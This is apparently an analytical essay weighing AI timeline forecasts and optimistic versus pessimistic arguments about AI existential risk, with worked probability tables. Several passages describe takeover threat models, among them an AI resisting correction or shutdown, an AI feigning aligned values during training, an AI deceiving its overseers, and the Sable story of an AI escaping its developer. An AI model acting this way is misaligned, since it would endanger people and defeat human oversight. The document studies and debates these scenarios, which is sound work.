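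Lifland both widened his range of dates and moved his median later. Widening the range allows for errors in either direction, and the past two years strongly support it. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085, so the dates he now favours were early but not excluded. Moving the median later assumes that the unknown errors mostly make forecasts too early. One general reason to assume this is that plans usually leave out delays. But by then participants in forecasting tournaments had repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark results, which was a reason to expect errors in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo also moved his median a year later that December, while raising the probability of both very early and very late dates. For him too, the wider range has so far held up better than the later median.

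### What the dates leave out

These models forecast when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work. They do not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. If a government restricted AI research, the forecast dates would be wrong, but that would not show a fault in the models.

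The harm in *AI 2027* came from assumptions separate from its timeline. In the story, AI systems come to value things such as power for their own sake. Lifland recalled in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group had given this particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because anyone's specific guess about an AI system's goals is likely to be wrong. Press coverage sometimes merged the two kinds of forecast. When the group lengthened its timelines, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article noted that the new forecast did not estimate when that might happen.

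METR treated the speed of AI progress and the level of catastrophic risk as separate questions. On the day it reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

In Carlsmith's argument, arrival dates directly affect only the first premise, and making that premise certain would raise his overall risk estimate to just 7.9%. Early arrival could also affect the later premises, since researchers would have less time to learn how to control such systems and governments would have less time to prepare. A forecaster who believes this has to estimate those effects separately, because no timeline model includes them.

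## Judging optimistic and pessimistic arguments about advanced AI

Someone who knew exactly when AI would overtake human researchers would still need an argument about what happens next. Much of the public debate focuses on four such arguments. Pessimists and optimists each have a short one of a sentence or two and a long one that fills a book or an essay.

### The arguments for pessimism

The short pessimistic argument is that companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than humans, nobody can reliably set those systems' goals, and capable systems with the wrong goals would take control of the future. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides this argument into three premises: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and the systems would be able to take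 control, either quickly or by slowly gathering power.

Goals can conflict without being hostile. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would still clash if there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the long pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system does well on its tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read the system's aims from those numbers. They argue that training on hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals persistently, but that these goals may be only loosely related to what the developers rewarded. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought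 out energy-rich food, but whose descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

A superhuman AI system with equally unforeseeable goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on, and no reason to spare them. It would also be better than people at planning and designing technology, so it would win any conflict. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the story of Sable, an AI system that escapes from the company that built it and eventually causes human extinction. They present the story as one possible course of events, not a forecast.

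In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a similar argument from earlier writers. In their version, an AI system improves its own design until it far surpasses humans. It resists correction because it cannot achieve its current goal if people switch it off or change that goal.

### The arguments for optimism

The short optimistic argument is that people have predicted disaster from many new technologies and humanity has survived them all. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* mentions nuclear fission and genetic engineering, and traces such fears to people's biases toward overvaluing what they already have and avoiding uncertainty.

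A good version of the argument allows that the people who gave the warnings may have been sensible. Grace recalls the "population bomb", the fear that population growth would outrun the food supply. The reasoning was compelling, but its abstractions did not fit the real world. If compelling arguments for disaster are common but the predicted disasters rarely happen, another such argument is weak evidence that disaster is coming.

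Narayanan and Kapoor make the long optimistic argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to spread as gradually. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

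Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. AlphaZero, an AI system, learned board games in a few hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of gradual testing.

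Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, so slow deployment gives society time to respond. They also think people can control AI systems without being sure of the systems' aims. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that such control does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. For the remaining dangers, they recommend resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery, instead of drastic restrictions on AI.

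### What each argument takes for granted

Grace is worried about AI herself, but she lists more than a dozen gaps in the short pessimistic argument. One is that a system can reliably push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. An AI system that helps Walmart make money might plan and forecast well but never consider manipulating everyone's brains. Companies may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

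Grace also thinks AI systems may learn human values closely enough. She argues that AI systems trained on photographs of faces do not produce faces without noses, so systems that learn from human behaviour might not leave out anything essential either. One reader replied that values are harder to observe than faces, and that behaviour includes mistakes. Grace accepts that a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to share its developers' values. The comparison with faces is good evidence that AI can learn what people value, but weaker evidence that it will act on those values.

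Grace's most important objection is that greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years. We should therefore not expect an AI system slightly cleverer than any human to outdo a whole society. But developers can run many copies of a system, and Grace agrees that AI with the combined ability of a million civilisations could probably take over. The danger depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it serves the systems' own goals.

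The long pessimistic argument shares these premises and adds that people will get no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares need this last premise to reach near-certainty, because if early AI systems try to take power and fail, developers can study what went wrong.

The short optimistic argument assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies and that each safe experience makes the next more likely to be safe. Astral Codex Ten, psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, describes a version about AI itself, in which safety researchers worried about systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. But suppose danger begins at some unknown size, equally likely to be reached at any of the next ten tenfold increases. The chance that it begins with the first increase is 1/10. If that increase is safe, the chance for the next is 1/9, then 1/8. If there is such a threshold,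 each safe increase therefore raises the risk of the next one, whereas under Laplace's rule it would lower it.

The crucial premise of the long optimistic argument is control. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not limit a criminal, or an AI system that escapes from its developer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point about criminals and rely on defenders instead. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair their systems. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks. But Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, so their optimism about misuse depends on governments doing much better than they have.

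In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will be adopted slowly and that it can be controlled without being aligned. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this would not show that AI is like past technologies. That objection is sound. Electricity, for example, spread slowly but never had aims of its own, so its history is good evidence about adoption but almost none about control.

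### Starting probabilities

The two short arguments suggest different reference classes. Optimists compare advanced AI to past inventions, while pessimists compare it to a more capable species. Alexander shows that the resulting risk estimates can differ widely. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming caused human extinction, which suggests a risk near 0%, but each of about a dozen human ancestors died out after a more intelligent successor appeared, which suggests a risk near 100%.

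Freitas-Groff found a much smaller gap when he collected data on both classes. For inventions that once seemed threatening, he used a variant of Laplace's rule that puts the chance that the next case is unsafe at 0.5/(n + 1) after n safe cases. Twelve safe inventions, for example, would give 3.8%. His average for the class was about 4%. His average chance of a species dying out because a more capable one arose was about 7%, though individual figures ranged from 0% to 67%. Alexander's figure was 100% because he counted only humanity's direct ancestors, whereas Freitas-Groff included many other animals, most of which survived.

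These averages depend on Freitas-Groff's own weights, and he warns that the work is rough. Across his classes, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Recognised threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases gave the lowest figures.

Neither long argument starts from a base rate. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability and say they are describing the median outcome. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of ending civilisation could accept their description, because civilisation would still survive in the median outcome. Their essay is therefore a reason to expect gradual change, but it cannot by itself show that the risk of catastrophe is small.

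### Testing the arguments on the past

Most past technologies had no aims, so the short pessimistic argument rarely applies to them. Grace applies it to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning, corporations should have destroyed us, but people have mostly kept them in check, although they cause real problems. This is probably largely because corporations consist of humans and depend on their cooperation. If so, pessimists need to add that AI systems will not depend on people in this way.

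*The Population Bomb* is a reason to be wary of the long pessimistic argument, because both go from a plausible mechanism to a confident prediction of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares have better support for their claim that new and complex machines often fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as the Castle Bravo test and the Space Shuttle did. But both of those failures were recoverable, so they do not support the claim that people will get no second chance.

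The short optimistic argument has always been right about human extinction, but if it had been wrong, no one would be here to notice. It is less reliable for smaller disasters. After 24 Shuttle flights without losing a crew, a NASA manager could have used it to dismiss engineers' fears about the 25th, in which *Challenger* was destroyed and its crew killed.

Zvi's *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's story of a security guard who hears noises at night and comes to assume they are always the wind. If the guard hears a noise every night and burglars come once in 15 years, always blaming the wind will be right about 99.98% of the time, but the guard will be useless because he will miss every burglary. Similarly, anyone who dismisses every warning of extinction will have an excellent record until a warning is correct.

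The long optimistic argument works well for electricity and computers, but it would have failed for the atomic bomb. The United States used the bomb in war less than a month after the first test because a single government could use it without waiting for businesses or the public to adopt it.

### What the arguments would have predicted by now

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the economic evidence as of spring 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them about slow effects on jobs, since American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. But many pessimists also expected modest economic effects before AI surpassed humans, so this evidence hardly helps decide between the two sides.

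A better test is their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction still held in summer 2026, but the best AI programs had almost caught up with a team of professionals. They also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and conceded that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. METR found that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is a step toward self-improving AI. They would reply that the obstacles to deploying AI lie outside the systems, so faster research would not remove them.

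The pessimists made few predictions about the period before superhuman AI. MIRI expected that once AI could do science as broadly as humans, it would vastly outperform them immediately or very soon afterwards. So far progress has been fast but uneven. In 2026 AI solved a famous mathematical problem, yet METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. This is some evidence against a sudden jump, though MIRI could reply that today's systems still lack the general scientific ability it meant.

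| | Short pessimistic | Long pessimistic | Short optimistic | Long optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hidden premise | Greater ability brings control | The first serious failure is the last | AI is like earlier technologies | People can control AI without reliably setting its aims |
| Starting probability | None stated; about 7% from more capable species | None stated; Soares ends above 90% | Near zero; about 4% from threatening inventions | None; describes the median outcome |
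| Past cases | Right about some species, wrong about corporations | Right that new machines fail, wrong about overpopulation | Right about extinction, wrong about *Challenger* | Right about electricity, wrong about the atomic bomb |
| Prediction for 2026 | Almost none | A sudden jump once AI can do science broadly | No catastrophe | Gradual economic change |
| If the hidden premise fails | Takeover no longer follows, but misuse remains | Near-certainty goes, and the risk could be low or high | Nothing remains of the argument | Slow economic change may still follow, but safety does not |

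Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. The table suggests this is true of all four arguments. None of them includes a method for adjusting a probability, say from 5% to 8%, when a premise weakens, so readers have to supply their own numbers.

### Who owes a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the pessimists should supply the models. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, so every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction. He suspected that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together.

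Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the fallacy of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax. It would be absurd to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, and give each a 1% chance, because a longer list would then make the aliens seem safer. Alexander also recalled that early in the Covid-19 outbreak, doctors treated the lack of evidence that the virus spread between people as evidence that it did not.

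Alexander is right that uncertainty does not make safety the default. But he also claims that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and this has the same weakness as the list of alien motives. With two possible outcomes, survival and extinction, the rule gives extinction a 50% chance. If we split survival into prosperity and misery, extinction gets 33%. Alexander's own estimate of the risk from AI is also 33%, but he bases it on long thought about the question, not on this rule.

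His reply also misses part of Cowen's case. Cowen argued that the present stability would end anyway and that international agreement to slow AI was not realistic, so refusing to go ahead would not avoid the uncertainty. He did not claim that AI was safe, and he had funded some alignment work. His argument is about which policies are possible, so a reader can accept it and still think the risk is 33%.

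In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen then called for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. Neither GPT-4 nor the people he asked could name one. He argued that if the risk is even 30%, someone should be able to model its basic mechanics. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes an interview in which he contrasted AI with Covid-19 and climate change, for which researchers have tested many models against data.

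One reader commenting on the challenge imagined asking, ten million years ago, for a mathematical model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, and the right answer depended on things nobody had seen, such as weapons. Another reader built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much less aligned once they can deceive their overseers. The reader said Cowen found the model cool but did not count it as evidence.

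He was right not to, because the model's builder had chosen the assumptions that produced the result. Formal models of AI risk now exist, including one by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that Faster, Please! describes, but nobody can test them against past catastrophes. Even Cowen's example of Covid-19 is less favourable than it seems, since about a third of the American models of deaths did worse than a forecast of no change.

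*Where's the foom?* lists earlier fears that scientists assessed formally, including the burning of the atmosphere and black holes from particle colliders. Those scientists could start from tested physics, but forecasters of AI risk cannot, so we should not expect a convincing model even if the danger is real. Suppose the chance that a convincing model would exist by now is 20% if the danger is real and 5% if it is not. The absence of such a model would then lower a 10% estimate of the probability of danger only to 8.6%.

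Anyone who states an extreme probability still owes an explanation of it, whether it is Soares's 90% or a sceptic's 0.01%.

Cowen accepts that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and, according to Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, signed a 2026 statement saying so. But The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has never been convinced that it will destroy the world.

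### Which arguments people hear

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere points out that people who find the case for AI risk convincing may spend years improving it, while people who find it absurd usually move on. The best objections may therefore never be published. One of his fellow forecasters compares this with Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. A newcomer who reads both sides will find the defenders better prepared, regardless of which side is right.

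Suppose eight people search for arguments that advanced AI is dangerous and two search for arguments that it isn't. If good arguments are equally easy to find on both sides, we would expect an eight-to-two split whether or not AI is dangerous, so the count would be no evidence either way. Someone who heard all ten arguments and treated each as doubling the odds in its favour would still multiply the odds of danger by 2⁶, or 64.

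Selection can favour optimists too, since AI companies have the money and staff to develop reassuring arguments. Swoboda and colleagues add that newspapers often report sceptical views of existential risk, but few academics have worked them out carefully. They examined the popular argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found no evidence that such talk causes hype and investment in AI, which is one of the argument's main claims.

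Sempere's own estimate was about 10%, and he considered estimates of 70% or 80% simply wrong. Besides raising the problem of selection, he distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, many of which date from before modern AI systems. His point about selection is a good reason to discount how convincing a set of arguments feels, but readers still have to look for flaws in the arguments themselves. Grace's list is valuable partly because she looked for flaws in a case she takes seriously. She concluded that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but saw no way to show that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

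### Credible dangers and detailed stories

A short argument can show that a danger is credible by describing a way the harm could happen that nothing we know rules out. The short pessimistic argument does this, which is enough to reject an estimate of zero but not to choose between 1% and 80%.

Words such as "probably" are too vague to show how likely the argument's conclusion is. If each of Grace's three premises has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 22%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 86%. Someone could describe both sets of premises as "probably true". Grace makes the same point using her own wish for romance. Controlling the universe would help her find it, but doing so would be so absurdly difficult that she never considers trying. Whether an AI system would try depends on how much easier the attempt would be for it, and the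 argument includes no estimate of this.

A detailed story such as Sable's has the opposite weakness. It is specific enough to criticise, but refuting it barely changes the estimate of total risk. If the risk from all causes is 10% and this story accounts for one percentage point of it, showing that the story is impossible lowers the risk to 9/99, or 9.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a chess game against a much stronger program, where a spectator can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

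The comparison helps only if AI would be that much stronger, and if the real world gives the stronger player as large an advantage as chess does. A critic of the general claim should therefore look for a step that every version of the story needs. For example, showing that no AI system could obtain enough computing power without people noticing would weaken the claim far more than showing that Sable could not have stolen a particular computer.

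Optimistic arguments should be judged the same way. If one hospital adopted an unsafe AI system overnight, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals in general. But evidence that an AI system had repeatedly evaded well-designed controls would count against their whole argument about safety.

### One judgement, made twice

Suppose a sceptic and a worried reader each estimate the chance that AI far more capable than humans, once someone builds it, will cause human extinction within fifty years. Each converts a base rate to odds, so 4% becomes 4 to 96, and then multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the chance of seeing that evidence if AI will cause extinction, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI won't.

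The sceptic starts from Freitas-Groff's 4% figure for threatening inventions, and the worried reader starts from his 7% figure for more capable species. The factors are invented, but each reflects one of the disagreements above.

| Input | Sceptic | Worried reader | Sceptic's answer after adopting the other's input | Worried reader's answer after adopting the other's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
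| Starting probability | 4% | 7% | 2.6% | 18% |
| Nobody can yet reliably set an AI system's aims | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6% | 14% |
| AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 17% |
| AI has not yet caused a very large disaster | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.3% | 12% |

The sceptic's final odds are 4/96 × 1.2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is a probability of 1.5%. The worried reader's final odds are 7/93 × 3 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

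The sceptic thinks people can control AI without perfecting its aims, so the failure to perfect them is nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. The worried reader thinks that in most safe worlds, researchers would have made more progress on this by now. They disagree about how much the speed of research matters, because the sceptic expects slow adoption to leave time for precautions however fast the research goes. They disagree most about what to infer from the scarcity of AI disasters so far. The sceptic expects a dangerous technology to cause smaller disasters first, while the worried reader expects little trouble until AI systems are strong enough to overpower people.

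Each reader can turn their answer into a range by trying other starting probabilities from the same class. Freitas-Groff's figures for threatening inventions run from 0.6% to 6.3%, which gives the sceptic a range of 0.2% to 2.4%. For more capable species, a different way of averaging gives 0.5%, and the highest single figure is 67%, so the worried reader's range is 2.6% to 92%. This range is much wider because the effects of new species on old ones have varied so much. Both ranges would be wider if the readers also varied their factors or allowed for overlapping evidence. For example, fast progress may partly explain why work on AI systems' aims has fallen behind.

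With these inputs, the choice of reference class explains less of the disagreement than any one of the three pieces of evidence. If the sceptic instead started from 1 in 10,000, the bottom of Freitas-Groff's overall range, the sceptic's answer would be about 0.004%, and the starting probability would account for more of the disagreement than everything else combined.

They may still agree on some policies. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion restriction on AI was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.2%. The sceptic's estimate of 1.5% meets that condition unless the sceptic thinks such AI has less than about a 14% chance of being built.

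New evidence could also bring the two estimates closer together. If AI causes a large disaster and people contain it, the sceptic can no longer take reassurance from the lack of disasters, and removing that factor raises the sceptic's estimate from 1.5% to 4.8%. The worried reader, who expected AI systems to wait until they could win, would learn that at least one dangerous system acted too early and that people stopped it.
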